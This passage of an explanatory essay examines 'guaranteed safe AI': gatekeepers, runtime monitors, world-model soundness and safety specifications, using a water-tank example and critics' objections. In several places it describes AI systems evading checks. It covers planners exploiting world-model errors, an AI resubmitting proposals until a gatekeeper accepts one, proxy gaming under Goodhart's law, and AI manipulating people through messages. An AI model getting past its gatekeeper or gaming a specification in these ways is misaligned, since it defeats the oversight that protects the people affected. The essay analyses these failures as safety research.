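The stored sequence is always safe, so the system is too, whatever the two controllers propose. The proof is by induction, like the one for the tank, and requires only a correct decision module and a safe sequence at the start. Mehmood and colleagues point out that safety alone would be trivial to guarantee, since a decision module could reject every proposal. They also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable, the backup finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts that sequence. In one of their case studies, neural networks steer a group of modelled F-16 aircraft. Two aircraft collide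 when the networks' commands take effect directly. When the decision module checks the commands first, fifteen aircraft cross a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart.

The design needs a safe state to retreat to. A car can pull over and stop, and a drone can land at the nearest emergency site. Aircraft can circle on separate paths until people intervene. An AI that designs molecules or writes software for publication has no obvious equivalent. Nobody can recall its work once others have copied it, so the gatekeeper has to block anything unsafe before release.

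### Limited approval and runtime monitors

Sometimes no permanent guarantee is possible. Suppose the original tank's outlet could release only 4 units per step. A long run of inflows of 5 would then eventually make the tank overflow, whatever the AI did. But from a level of 80, a fully open outlet would keep the tank within its limit for ten steps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited period like this. Unless the verifier approves it again when the period ends, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode. For the tank, this could mean closing the inflow.

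Shorter periods are easier to verify and leave less time for errors in the world model to matter. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Renewing the approval every 100 steps does not by itself improve the bound for 10,000 steps, because the risk still accumulates across the 100 periods. Renewals help only if people or machines use them to find and correct errors. The verifier also has to finish each renewal on time, which gets harder as the periods get shorter.

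A runtime monitor checks for such errors while the system runs. If the tank is at 70 and the outflow is 3, the model predicts a next level between 69 and 72. A reading of 74 means that the inflow was 7 or that the gauge or valve is faulty. The monitor then alerts the operators and hands control to the backup, which opens the outlet to 6. If the inflow stays at 7, the level still rises by 1 per step, but the operators have sixteen steps to reduce it before the tank goes over its limit. If the tank had been at 90 when the inflow jumped to 7, an approved outflow of 5 would have let the level reach 92 before the monitor detected anything.

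The proof shows that the tank will not overflow if the inflow stays between 2 and 5 and the equipment works as modelled. No proof can establish that the real pipes and valves will meet these conditions, so a monitor checks them while the system runs. For this reason, Dalrymple recommends monitoring even when engineers have already verified the AI controller, and says the monitor should track the measurements on which the safety proof depends. Ammann describes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup together, as one system. Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the approach, calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, but says it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He would be right if the guarantee were unconditional, but this one depends on the conditions that the monitor checks.

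The objection still partly applies to the name "guaranteed safe". If people install a monitor because they doubt the model, their confidence that the tank will not overflow depends on how likely the model is to fail and how often the monitor would catch the failure in time, and the proof about the tank does not establish either.

### Three scales

Not every approach in the family aims at proofs as strong as the one for the tank. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, specifications and verifiers on separate scales, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

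| Scale | A low level | A middle level | A high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World models (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| Specifications (0–7) | 2: ordinary language, as interpreted by a black-box AI | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to express | 7: a complete formal account of everything people might want, in every context |
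| Verifiers (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |

Level 5 on the first scale uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. This could suit a requirement that concerns only the output, such as requiring an answer to be a valid proof of a given theorem. Verifier level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read and check themselves, and the tank proof is short enough. The tank's specification is at level 3, and so is its world model if experts have checked the limits on the inflow.

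A system may mix levels, such as by using a strict model for its sensors and a looser one for the people around it. But a high level on one scale does not compensate for a very low one on another. For example, a level-9 proof about a level-1 simulator would be sound, but the simulator may be wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues do not list the combinations that count as guaranteed safe, but their definition excludes some. The specification has to be mathematical, which rules out specification levels 0 to 2. A level-0 world model also fails, because its assumptions about the system's surroundings are only implicit. A level-1 world model is doubtful, since it is hard to tell whether a simulator that nobody can inspect covers every relevant effect. Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. A level-8 verifier can run for a limited time and then report how much it has not yet covered.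 The definition also accepts guarantees from verifiers at levels 6 and 7, but these establish only that the answer would be right eventually, with enough computation, and people might not have time to wait for it in a fast takeoff.

Dalrymple and colleagues name seven central examples of the family, and five of them show how much the approaches vary. Berkeley computer scientist Sanjit Seshia's verified AI is the closest to existing engineering. It specifies how a whole system should behave when the parts are too hard to specify. For example, engineers may be unable to formally define recognising a pedestrian, but they can require that the car not hit one. Going by the descriptions of the levels, such specifications are at level 3, and the verifier reaches level 9 when a proof succeeds.

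Dalrymple's own plan uses world models (level 3) and specifications (level 5) that AI helps to write and people audit. Its proofs bound the probability of harm, which is level 9 for verifiers. Tegmark and Omohundro also want formal proofs, but with level 4 world models that go down to the physics of the hardware. Their specifications can be quite narrow, for example, that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials.

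Yoshua Bengio proposes using machine learning to infer many possible theories from data, then using those theories to estimate the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rate his world model at level 2, or level 4 if it passes additional checks. Its estimates improve with more computation, but that property alone meets only verifier level 6.

Stuart Russell, also at Berkeley, treats the AI and a person as partners in a game. They share a goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the AI has to learn from what the person does and respond to feedback. A proof could show that the AI benefits the person within this game. The closest match on the specification scale is level 4, where a formal statement contains parts that the AI has learned. Such a proof would be only as reliable as its model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want, which is much harder to check than the inflow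 to a tank.

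## World models: can a proof about a model hold in the world?

In the tank example, the gatekeeper relies on a model in which between 2 and 5 units of water flow in per step. If the real inflow can reach 8, the tank can go over its limit of 90. At a level of 88, the gatekeeper accepts an outflow of 3 because the model allows a next level of at most 90, but an inflow of 8 raises the level to 93. The proof is still valid, since it only covers inflows between 2 and 5. Premise 4 of the argument is that people can build a sound model, meaning one that leaves out nothing that can really happen.

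A sound model can be imprecise, meaning that it allows much that can't really happen. It also needs to be sound only for effects that matter to the specification. The tank's model, for example, can ignore the water's temperature.

Precision still matters, because a proof has to cover everything the model allows. If engineers widen the modelled inflow to between 2 and 6, the gatekeeper can still protect the tank by opening the outlet fully, to 6, whenever it refuses a proposal. If they widen it to between 2 and 8, no controller can protect the tank, because the level could rise by 2 in every step even with the outlet fully open. This second model is sound, but engineers can learn from it only that the tank needs a bigger outlet.

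### Combining ranges with probabilities

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes models that give probabilities for some quantities and only ranges for others. Suppose the tank's inflow is normally between 2 and 5, but an occasional burst raises it to as much as 8. We know only that the chance of a burst in any step is at most one in a thousand, whatever happened before. The model includes both ranges and this limit, but it doesn't specify which inflows within a range are more likely, or how likely a burst is within the limit. This uncertainty is Knightian, so a proof has to hold for every possibility the model allows.

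The gatekeeper can prepare for bursts by aiming for a level of at most 87 instead of 90. It accepts an outflow only if any normal inflow would leave the level at 87 or below, and otherwise opens the outlet fully. If the tank starts at 87 or below, one burst can take it to 90 at most. After two normal steps the level is back to 88 or below, and the tank can take another burst without exceeding 90. The level can therefore exceed 90 only if two bursts come in a row or with one normal step between them. In 10,000 steps there are fewer than 20,000 pairs of steps this close together, and the chance of bursts in both steps of a pair is at most one in a million. So the probability that the level ever exceeds 90 is at most 2%.

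Without the limit on the chance of a burst, bursts could occur in every step, and no such guarantee would be possible. But this limit may be the weakest assumption in the model. Real floods last for a while, so one burst makes another more likely. If a second burst nearly always follows the first, the chance for each pair is close to one in a thousand, and the calculation no longer gives a useful bound.

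A model can also be sound while leaving out detail. Dalrymple and colleagues define a sound abstraction by comparing two procedures. The first runs the real system for a step and then describes the result in the model's terms. The second describes the starting state in the model's terms and then runs the model for a step. The model is sound if the second procedure allows every result that the first can produce. For example, a model might record only which ten-unit band the water level is in. If the level is between 80 and 90, an outflow of 4 could let it reach 91, so the model has to allow the band above 90. The gatekeeper must then refuse an outflow of 4 even when the real level is 82 and could not rise above 83.

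### Whether the error rate stays fixed

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model may be wrong, and they give (1 − ε)^n as a lower bound on the probability that a guarantee holds over n steps. Here ε limits the chance of a model error in each step, given that the model has been right so far. Over 10,000 steps, lowering ε from one in ten thousand to one in a million raises the bound from about 37% to about 99%. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error in each step, and errors may be linked, the strongest bound available is 1 − nε. That is still 99% when ε is one in a million, but zero when it is one in ten thousand.

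People have to estimate ε from observations, so the rule of three applies here too, but only while conditions stay the same. Such evidence is hard to obtain for machines that act in the physical world. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that obtaining it is increasingly what limits progress on AI-written programs for robots and laboratories. The evidence can also be wrong. The paper cites a benchmark on which the best of thirteen AI judges scored 0.77 at telling whether a robot had succeeded, where guessing would score 0.5.

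Even a well-measured ε may no longer apply once a capable AI chooses the actions. Suppose the tank's gauge is exact up to 88, but above that it reads 2 units too low. In ordinary use the tank is rarely that full, so the model is almost never wrong. But an AI that tries to store as much water as possible, even with no hostile aim, will keep the level near the limit, where the gauge is wrong. At a true level of 89 the gauge reads 87, so the gatekeeper accepts an outflow of 2, and the water can reach 92.

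Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example*, measured a similar effect in learned world models, which are neural networks that predict the results of actions. In one task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. A planner tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, and generates new sequences similar to those. The resulting plans succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, although the predicted results kept improving.

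A longer search found plans that looked good only because the model was wrong about them. Tian and colleagues could compare a successful plan with a later one that failed on 61 problems, and the model scored the failed plan higher every time. Measures based on the model's own predictions could tell such plans apart little better than guessing. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had already solved, while the other six lost at most 8%.

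*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains how this can happen. Developers usually train a model on a fixed set of examples, but a planner looks for the actions that score best, which may lead to states that are rare or absent in those examples. Small errors then accumulate as the planner predicts further ahead. The paper proposes continuing to train the model on the results of the planner's own proposals. *PROWL* (2026) deliberately searches for situations that the model gets wrong, then trains on them. Tian and colleagues instead use a small network to infer which actions would produce the predicted states, and they penalise plans whose actions don't match. This raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%.

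All these models are trained simulators, and nobody claims they are sound. If a model's ranges hold in every state the AI can reach, whatever it does, the AI has no errors to exploit. The experiments matter for models that are only probably right. For those, ε has to cover the worst actions the AI might choose, and measurements under ordinary operation don't show that it does.

*CriticJEPA: World Models Are Better Critics Than Optimizers* (2026) recommends using a model to judge plans rather than to search for them. A gatekeeper already uses its model this way, but an AI that can resubmit plans until one passes is still using the model to search. If errors in the model cause the gatekeeper to accept one in a million unsafe proposals, an AI that submits three million independent unsafe proposals has a 95% chance of getting at least one accepted. Limiting attempts would help, although an AI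 with its own copy of the model could search before submitting anything.

### Learned models that come with error estimates

Robots that work from camera images usually need a learned model, since nobody can write equations for everything a camera might see. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) measure such a model's errors while the robot operates. After each step, their safety filter compares the predicted state with the one inferred from the camera. If recent errors are large, the filter uses a wider range of states around the next prediction and bases its action on the most dangerous state in that range.

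A test of this used a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and travels 1.5 times as fast as it did in training. An earlier method treats disagreement among several predictors as a warning, but the predictors were all wrong in the same way, so it gave no warning and the car hit an obstacle. The new filter detected the prediction errors and steered the car away in time.

The theorem limits the fraction of steps in which the real error is larger than the filter allows for. With all tolerances set to 5% and an adaptation rate of 0.05, the chance is at least 95% that no more than 120 of 1,000 steps exceed the allowance. This is a useful check on a robot's model, but any one of those 120 steps could be fatal in a one-shot setting. The theorem also assumes that the new journey is exchangeable with the ones used for calibration, which roughly means that nothing statistical sets it apart. The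 guarantee therefore doesn't cover a car on a kind of road missing from those journeys, although the filter may still help.

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) writes that researchers can already learn models whose error they can measure, but the error estimates are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. He describes a delivery robot that trains mainly in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes that a verifier treat such a route as uncertified until the robot has enough data about it. This would preserve soundness but rule out some useful routes.

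*World Models in Pieces* (2026) also certifies a model in parts. It shows that an agent's choices among suitable goals reveal the probabilities it implicitly assigns to particular events, but it bounds the error only for events on which the agent has shown competence.

*Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that an arbitrarily small error in a model's predictions can reverse its ranking of two actions. It also proves that a model can be as wrong as possible about what happens next and still value every policy correctly, for example because its errors concern only things that don't matter. People therefore have to compare the error with what is at stake in the decision. The paper proposes certifying a new policy only if it is better than the old one in every world considered possible. This is similar to a sound over-approximation, and likewise fails if the real world is not among those considered.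 In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that cites 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also conclude that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety.

### Physical machines and missing measurements

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI whom Ammann quotes at length, doubts that proofs about software can be extended to physical processes. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the craft would land successfully or that a short circuit or faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software.

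Ammann replies that a model can leave out most physical detail if it is accurate at the level that matters. She cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model, but three extra simulated springs represented it well enough for the robot to beat most people. She acknowledges that nobody has certified a limit on the error of this simplification. The robot shows that a simplified model can be useful in a game where a missed ball loses only a point, but it doesn't show that the model is sound.

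Dickson also objects that a proof about the physical world would need detailed and complete measurements of its starting state. Ammann answers that only precise predictions need this. In the tank, for example, a gauge that may be off by 1 in either direction is good enough if the gatekeeper allows for the error. At a reading of 88, the true level could be 89, so the gatekeeper must require an outflow of at least 4 instead of 3.

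This works for the tank because the uncertainty about the starting level doesn't grow. In a chaotic system, small differences grow quickly. If an uncertainty of 0.001 doubles with every step, it grows to about 1 after ten steps and about 1,000 after twenty. Ammann accepts that the approach is best suited to areas that scientists understand well and where chaos doesn't dominate.

Dalrymple and colleagues also grant Dickson part of his point. They note that even a perfect theory of physics could not establish whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. People would have to infer those facts from data and allow for what they don't know. For physics itself, they suggest requiring that the system never leave the conditions in which current theories are known to be accurate.

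### Viruses and DNA synthesis

Dickson and Ammann disagree most concretely about biology. Companies and laboratories use synthesis machines to make DNA to order, and Dickson argues that nobody should expect a provably safe machine. According to Ammann, Dickson's argument is that predicting how harmful a virus will be would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level.

Ammann agrees that this would be necessary to predict how often a particular patient will cough, but thinks it is much easier to guarantee that a virus cannot infect people. A virus has to enter a cell to infect it. Her test would pair each protein encoded by the virus's genes with each protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, a model of a patch of the cell's membrane 100 nanometres in radius would show whether the viral protein can let the virus enter. If no pair allows entry, the virus cannot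 infect a person.

The test is meant to be a sound over-approximation, because it treats every virus that can enter a human cell as dangerous. Ammann points out that it would therefore forbid some helpful gene therapies, many of which use modified viruses to carry genes into cells. But the test may not be sound even for viruses. HIV normally needs two different proteins on the human cell, so a test that checks one pair of viral and human proteins at a time could miss it unless any binding counts as a warning. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, which a model of the bare proteins would leave out. The test also does not cover viruses that destroy crops or genes for toxins.

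Ammann's fuller plan treats binding as a warning. Scientists would flag every DNA sequence whose product binds strongly to proteins on human cells, including the sequences for many useful drugs. They would then design an antibody against each flagged product, and synthesis machines would refuse only the sequences for which no antibody works. Hospitals could make the antibodies, and a monitoring network would look for the flagged sequences in the environment. She says all this is too hard at present. Safety would also depend on how quickly people could detect an outbreak and produce the antibodies, so the plan would not prove that an outbreak cannot happen.

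In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro explains that he and Tegmark assume a list of permitted sequences, drawn up by something like a biosafety board, and want a proof that the machine cannot make anything else. He says they never proposed a system that works out which sequences are safe. Their proof would need a model of the machine and of possible attacks on it, but no model of the human body.

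The board would have to get the biology right, including whether someone could join two harmless pieces into something dangerous. It could also approve only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, since there are about 10^60 DNA sequences 100 letters long. A researcher who needed a new one would have to wait for approval. This may be acceptable for a machine that makes standard products, but it would be a serious obstacle in a research laboratory.

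Dalrymple and colleagues think machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens could be built soon. Their more ambitious example is an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Dickson's objection is much stronger against this second goal, which requires predicting what people might do with the product as well as its biology.

### Soundness without a useful result

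Hatfield-Dodds goes further than Dickson. In a comment under Ammann's post, he calls it "risible" to claim that people can build sound, non-vacuous over-approximations. A model is vacuous if it allows so much that nothing worthwhile follows from it, as with the tank model that allows an inflow of up to 8. He also complains that advocates defend the method's feasibility with examples from closed, well-understood areas but base its importance on powerful AI in general.

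The first charge doesn't hold in every setting. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers have already written models by hand for aircraft and car controllers where they know or control the operating environment. Engineers can also change the environment to fit the model. If a valve on the tank's inlet physically limits the inflow to 5, the original model becomes sound, provided the valve works. Omohundro makes a similar argument in his comment, comparing the method to the design rules that chip makers follow to keep their products predictable.

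Hatfield-Dodds has the better case for open settings, because nobody has published a model of a city, an economy or a research laboratory that is both sound and precise enough for a strong safety proof. The limits Ammann places on the method partly support his view. She expects it to suit electrical grids, supply chains and research processes, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open. She adds that many narrow systems could together cover a lot of valuable work. This is plausible, but the guarantee would then depend on keeping a very capable AI within those areas.

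Dalrymple and colleagues are also optimistic because the most worrying AI systems would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably. If such an AI is possible, they argue, an accurate enough model of the world should be possible too. This doesn't quite follow, because a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong, whereas an attacker needs only one plan that works. For example, a person can burn down a house without being able to predict where the flames will spread. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in weights that nobody can read, in which case people could not use it as an auditable model.

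### Modelling people

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate, and note that an accurate one would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest using a less precise model that lists a range of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for every combination of these behaviours.

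People are hard to model because they can do so many things. If a car travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) needs two seconds to stop, a pedestrian who moves at up to 2 metres per second can cover 4 metres in that time. If the model allows pedestrians to step out at any moment, the car has to slow down whenever someone ahead is within 4 metres of its path, which on a city street is nearly always. Drivers go faster because they assume that pedestrians will usually stay on the pavement. A model with that assumption is more useful, but it is sound only if people behave that way.

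Large numbers of people can be easier to model than individuals. Ammann thinks the approach can work where individual choices average out, as they mostly do in the demand for electricity. But averages become unreliable when many people react to the same thing. In Britain, demand jumps when millions of viewers put the kettle on after a popular television programme. An AI that could send messages to millions of people might cause much larger swings, which a model based on past averages would not include.

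An AI that deliberately manipulates people is harder still. One commenter under Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. If the model allows a person to do anything after reading a message, hardly any message can be proved safe. Another commenter suggested assuming that people are safe from manipulation as long as they receive fewer than N bits of information from the AI. If each use of the AI reveals at most one bit, as in Ammann's scheme for unique answers, people could use it about N times.

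This assumption is simple enough to use in a proof, but there is little reason to believe it for any useful N. With 20 bits, an AI can choose between about a million different messages. The commenter adds that the limit would probably depend on time, since 1,000 bits in a minute may be more dangerous than 1,000 bits in a year. Drugs or disease can change people's behaviour without any message. The commenter concedes that nobody knows a good value for N today, and proposes finding higher safe values by testing small numbers of bits on volunteers. If a trial found no problems, it would show only that the AI had not manipulated those volunteers in a way anyone noticed.

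## Safety specifications: can the right property be written down?

In the tank example, the gatekeeper keeps the water level at or below 90 and sets the outflow to 5 whenever it refuses a proposal. Suppose the outlet feeds a stream that runs through a village and floods if it receives more than 4 units per step. The gatekeeper floods the village every time it refuses a proposal. The tank stays within its limit, the model of the tank is accurate and the proof is valid, but the specification leaves out the village. This is an example of the specification gap, since people formally specified a water level but meant to prevent floods. Premise 5 of the argument is that people can write a specification that covers the harms that matter.

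If somebody notices the village in time, they can add a rule that the outflow must never exceed 4. But up to 5 units flow into the tank per step, so no controller can keep both rules through a long run of high inflow. People then have to widen the stream or decide which rule takes priority. For driverless cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook", a set of formal rules ranked by priority. A computer can check whether the rules conflict, but people have to choose the ranking. The choice may be hard for a real reservoir, because an overflow could wash away the dam and damage the village far more than a flooded stream would.

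### What different kinds of specification leave out

Engineers already write narrow limits by hand for many automatic controllers. For example, a robot must not collide with anything, or a drone must stay inside a certain region. People can check these limits because they are short, but they leave out every harm that nobody thought to list. Even a short limit may need a long definition. When Goldhaber and Hatfield-Dodds agreed to bet on whether anyone would make a lock with a proof that nobody can pick it, another reader asked whether "pick" would include using a purpose-built device, or a robot arm that took the key from its owner's pocket. The bettors left such questions to an arbiter.

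Narrow limits are also hard to find for open-ended tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so a proof would need a very detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to tell what a neural network believes. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

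Another option is to put learned concepts inside a logical formula. The formula might say that the outflow must never exceed 2 while a person is in the stream, with a neural network detecting people from camera images. The logic is exact, but the proof relies on the network's output. If the network classifies a swimmer as a log, the gatekeeper can approve a dangerous release.

People can also try to learn the whole specification from human behaviour. Suppose an operator has always kept the tank's level between 40 and 60. The operator might do this because levels above 65 are dangerous, but might also do it if the danger began at 90. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, most kinds of data leave some ambiguity of this sort, even in unlimited amounts. The learned specification is also usually unreadable, so people cannot easily find the mistake by inspecting it.

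In Dalrymple's own plan, AI drafts a specification in many small parts and people audit each one. The specification would still omit anything that both the AI and the auditors overlook, and people may be worse at auditing than they think. *STL* (2023) describes an experiment in which people judged whether rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time, would make a system behave safely. The results suggest that such rules are not inherently easy for people to interpret, and that experts in formal methods overestimate how easy they are.

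A general definition of harm would avoid the need to list harms one by one. ARIA's sample specification counts only people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. If the AI floods the village at noon, and a storm would have flooded it at one o'clock anyway, then by this test the AI harmed nobody. In 2022, Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (also a co-author of the position paper) published a definition that handles such cases better. Roughly, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome worse for them than some default level of wellbeing. They use a separate formal theory to determine what caused what, and under it the AI caused the noon flood even though a storm was coming.

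To apply this definition, people still have to supply a causal model, a measure of how good each outcome is for each person, and the default. For example, if the AI holds back water during a drought, whether it harms a farmer downstream depends on whether the default includes irrigation. The definition also doesn't settle how to compare a small harm to thousands of people with a grave harm to one. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern point out that adding up expected harms can give unacceptable answers.

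Finally, people can look for a conservative condition, which is sufficient for safety but doesn't define it. A list of permitted DNA sequences is one example. For the village, the rule could be that the stream must never carry more water than it has carried every spring for fifty years. This rule doesn't require a definition of harm or even of a flood, but it forbids some harmless releases, and it may not be sufficient if someone has recently built a house on the bank. Dalrymple and colleagues mention much broader conditions, such as that the AI has no incentive to influence the outside world. A system that runs a power grid could hardly meet that condition, because its job is to influence the grid.

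### Why optimisation widens the gap

Many specifications use a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what people care about. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose 10,000 release schedules keep the tank within its limits, but ten of them flood the village. An operator who picks a schedule at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a flood. Now suppose the outlet drives a turbine, and those ten schedules earn the most money because they release a lot of water when electricity is expensive. An AI that maximises revenue under the same specification will choose one of them every time, and years of safe operation by people would not have revealed the problem.

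Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, such as a fixed limit on the water level. Once the water is within the limit, the AI gains nothing by lowering it further, whereas an AI told to make the level as low as possible would always have a reason to lower it more. This is a real advantage, but the AI in the example already satisfies the specification completely and still causes the flood in pursuit of revenue.

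Li and colleagues report several cases from robotics in which AI systems scored well on a formal measure but badly in human judgement. In one set of experiments, nine simulated walking and crawling controllers scored more than 75% of a reference reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. In another, training a robot's controller against a learned judge made the robot handle the wrong object more often, by 10.9 percentage points.

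The checks are often wrong too. Li and colleagues describe an audit that found 22 bugs in seven simulation benchmarks for robots. One benchmark counted a bottle as placed in a bin when the robot had knocked it off the table. In a separate analysis of 413 failed attempts by an AI agent, 79 failed because of a condition that the instructions never stated, and 19 because the check contradicted the instructions. The researchers who wrote these checks were describing simple household tasks in worlds they had programmed themselves, so a specification for a real city or laboratory is likely to contain more errors.

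### Measured errors in turning words into formulas

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) defines its title term as the automatic translation of what a user wants into statements a computer can check. Its first example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that appears twice, which gives 1, 3, 4. A proof can establish that a program does one of these, but only the user knows which they wanted. Lahiri therefore considers checking that specifications match what the user wants the central bottleneck.

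Expert reviewers can miss simple errors in a specification. Lahiri describes an AI-written specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated test exposed the error by altering correct results and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions.

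Users may find it easier to judge examples than formulas. The TiCoder system looks for inputs on which several AI-written programs give different results, and the user then says whether a particular result is right. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) measured the error rate on 541 short statements about Java programs. The paper's tool has a language model translate each statement into a formula, translate the formula back into English and compare the two versions clause by clause. It also tests the formula on the program. If two plausible readings remain, it asks the user about a case where they differ. In the experiments, a program with access to the right answer replaced the user. With a fairly small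 model, the share of the tool's answers that were correct rose from 75% to 91.6% on one set of statements and from 64% to 85% on another.

This is a large improvement, but errors add up in a long specification. If each of twenty statements has a 91.6% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is about 17%.

Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer is a limited safeguard, because the model may repeat a mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should find the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is no such place. Out of 30 attempts at a specification, only five were correct and eight made the same mistake of always allowing −1 as an answer, so the most common answer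 would have been wrong.

One way to catch errors in specifications written by a model is to have it write each one separately in two small formal languages, designed so that the model cannot copy a formula's structure from one to the other. The specification is accepted only if an automated solver proves the two versions equivalent. On the harder of two sets of programming problems, when models wrote specifications directly, between 9% and 28% passed every test, depending on the model. Of the specifications that the two-language method accepted, between 50% and 64% passed, but it accepted one for only about 9% of the problems. Errors also remained partly correlated. When two attempts were both wrong, they contained the same mistake 5.7% of the time, compared with 10.1% when the model used a single language.

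Dai and colleagues used small models, and stronger ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But each of these tasks concerned a single short program with a written description. Li and colleagues cite an older experiment showing that a well-formed formal statement may not express what was intended. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Planning software could solve 94.4% of the resulting problems, but only 24.8% matched the description.

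### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers have tried for decades to define security precisely enough to prove it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked in cryptography, writes that people often prove a scheme secure and later discover that the proof, or the definition of security behind it, was wrong. He expects "safety" for AI to be much harder to define than security, and doubts that there will be decades to refine the definition.

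The remote-login program SSH illustrates his point. In 2002, Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre proved several versions of its encryption secure. Their definition assumed that a receiver handles each message as a whole. But messages arrive in pieces, and the receiver has to decrypt the beginning first to learn how long the message is. In 2009, Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson published an attack that exploits this. The attacker sends a piece of somebody else's encrypted text as the start of a new message, then adds data a little at a time until the receiver reports an error. The amount of data needed reveals the length that the receiver read, which gives the attacker 32 bits of the secret text.

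The attack succeeded only about once in 262,000 tries, but a secure scheme should have made success far rarer. It also worked against a version that the 2002 proof covered, even though the proof contained no mistake. In the terms of guaranteed safe AI, the fault lay partly in the specification and partly in the world model, since a definition of security also describes what an attacker can do. Paterson and Watson later wrote a definition that covered messages arriving in pieces and proved another version of SSH secure under it. Learning from experience in this way took years, even though SSH was widely used and anyone could read its design.

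Omohundro replied to Wei Dai that the urgent task is the more modest one of proving that infrastructure such as voting and banking systems resists particular classes of attack. He thinks the deeper philosophical questions can wait. Wei Dai accepted that this was more feasible, but pointed out that proving a voting system works as designed doesn't protect against threats such as biological weapons made with AI.

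Wei Dai had raised a harder problem in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, where "Friendliness" means that an AI has goals that are good for people. He imagines living in an impregnable fortress while a hostile AI uses a convincing but wrong philosophical argument to persuade him to give up his goals. He asks whether his property rights are still secure, since nobody has broken in or taken anything by force, and how anyone could define "subverted" without referring to the person's goals.

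A rule against false statements would not stop an AI from misleading people with carefully selected true ones. A rule against changing people's minds would forbid teaching. The rule could allow only changes that a person would approve of after careful thought, but the specification would then need a formal account of careful thought and of what the person would conclude. Wei Dai therefore believes that a sufficiently general solution to security is essentially the same as a solution to Friendliness. If he is right, guaranteed safe AI can avoid specifying human values only where the AI has little opportunity to influence what people think.

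### A specification for a biology laboratory

Hatfield-Dodds posed the biology-laboratory challenge mentioned earlier. He gave the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on preventing engineered pandemics, as an example of what the specification should not block.

A safety specification for a biology lab could begin with physical containment. The air pressure inside must stay below the pressure outside, the two doors of the airlock must never be open together, and waste must stay above a set temperature for a set time before it leaves. Engineers can measure all of this and could probably prove that a well-designed building meets these requirements. But meeting them would not stop a researcher from emailing the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus to anyone.

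A specification that bans work with listed viruses would stop much vaccine research and miss any virus not on the list. A ban on results that would help somebody start a pandemic comes closer to what people mean, but whether a result would help depends on what strangers know and intend. The same experiment may also help both defenders and attackers. If scientists find out which mutations let a virus spread between people, health agencies can watch for those mutations and an attacker can try to create them. Anyone writing the specification would have to weigh these uses against each other, and experts disagree about how.

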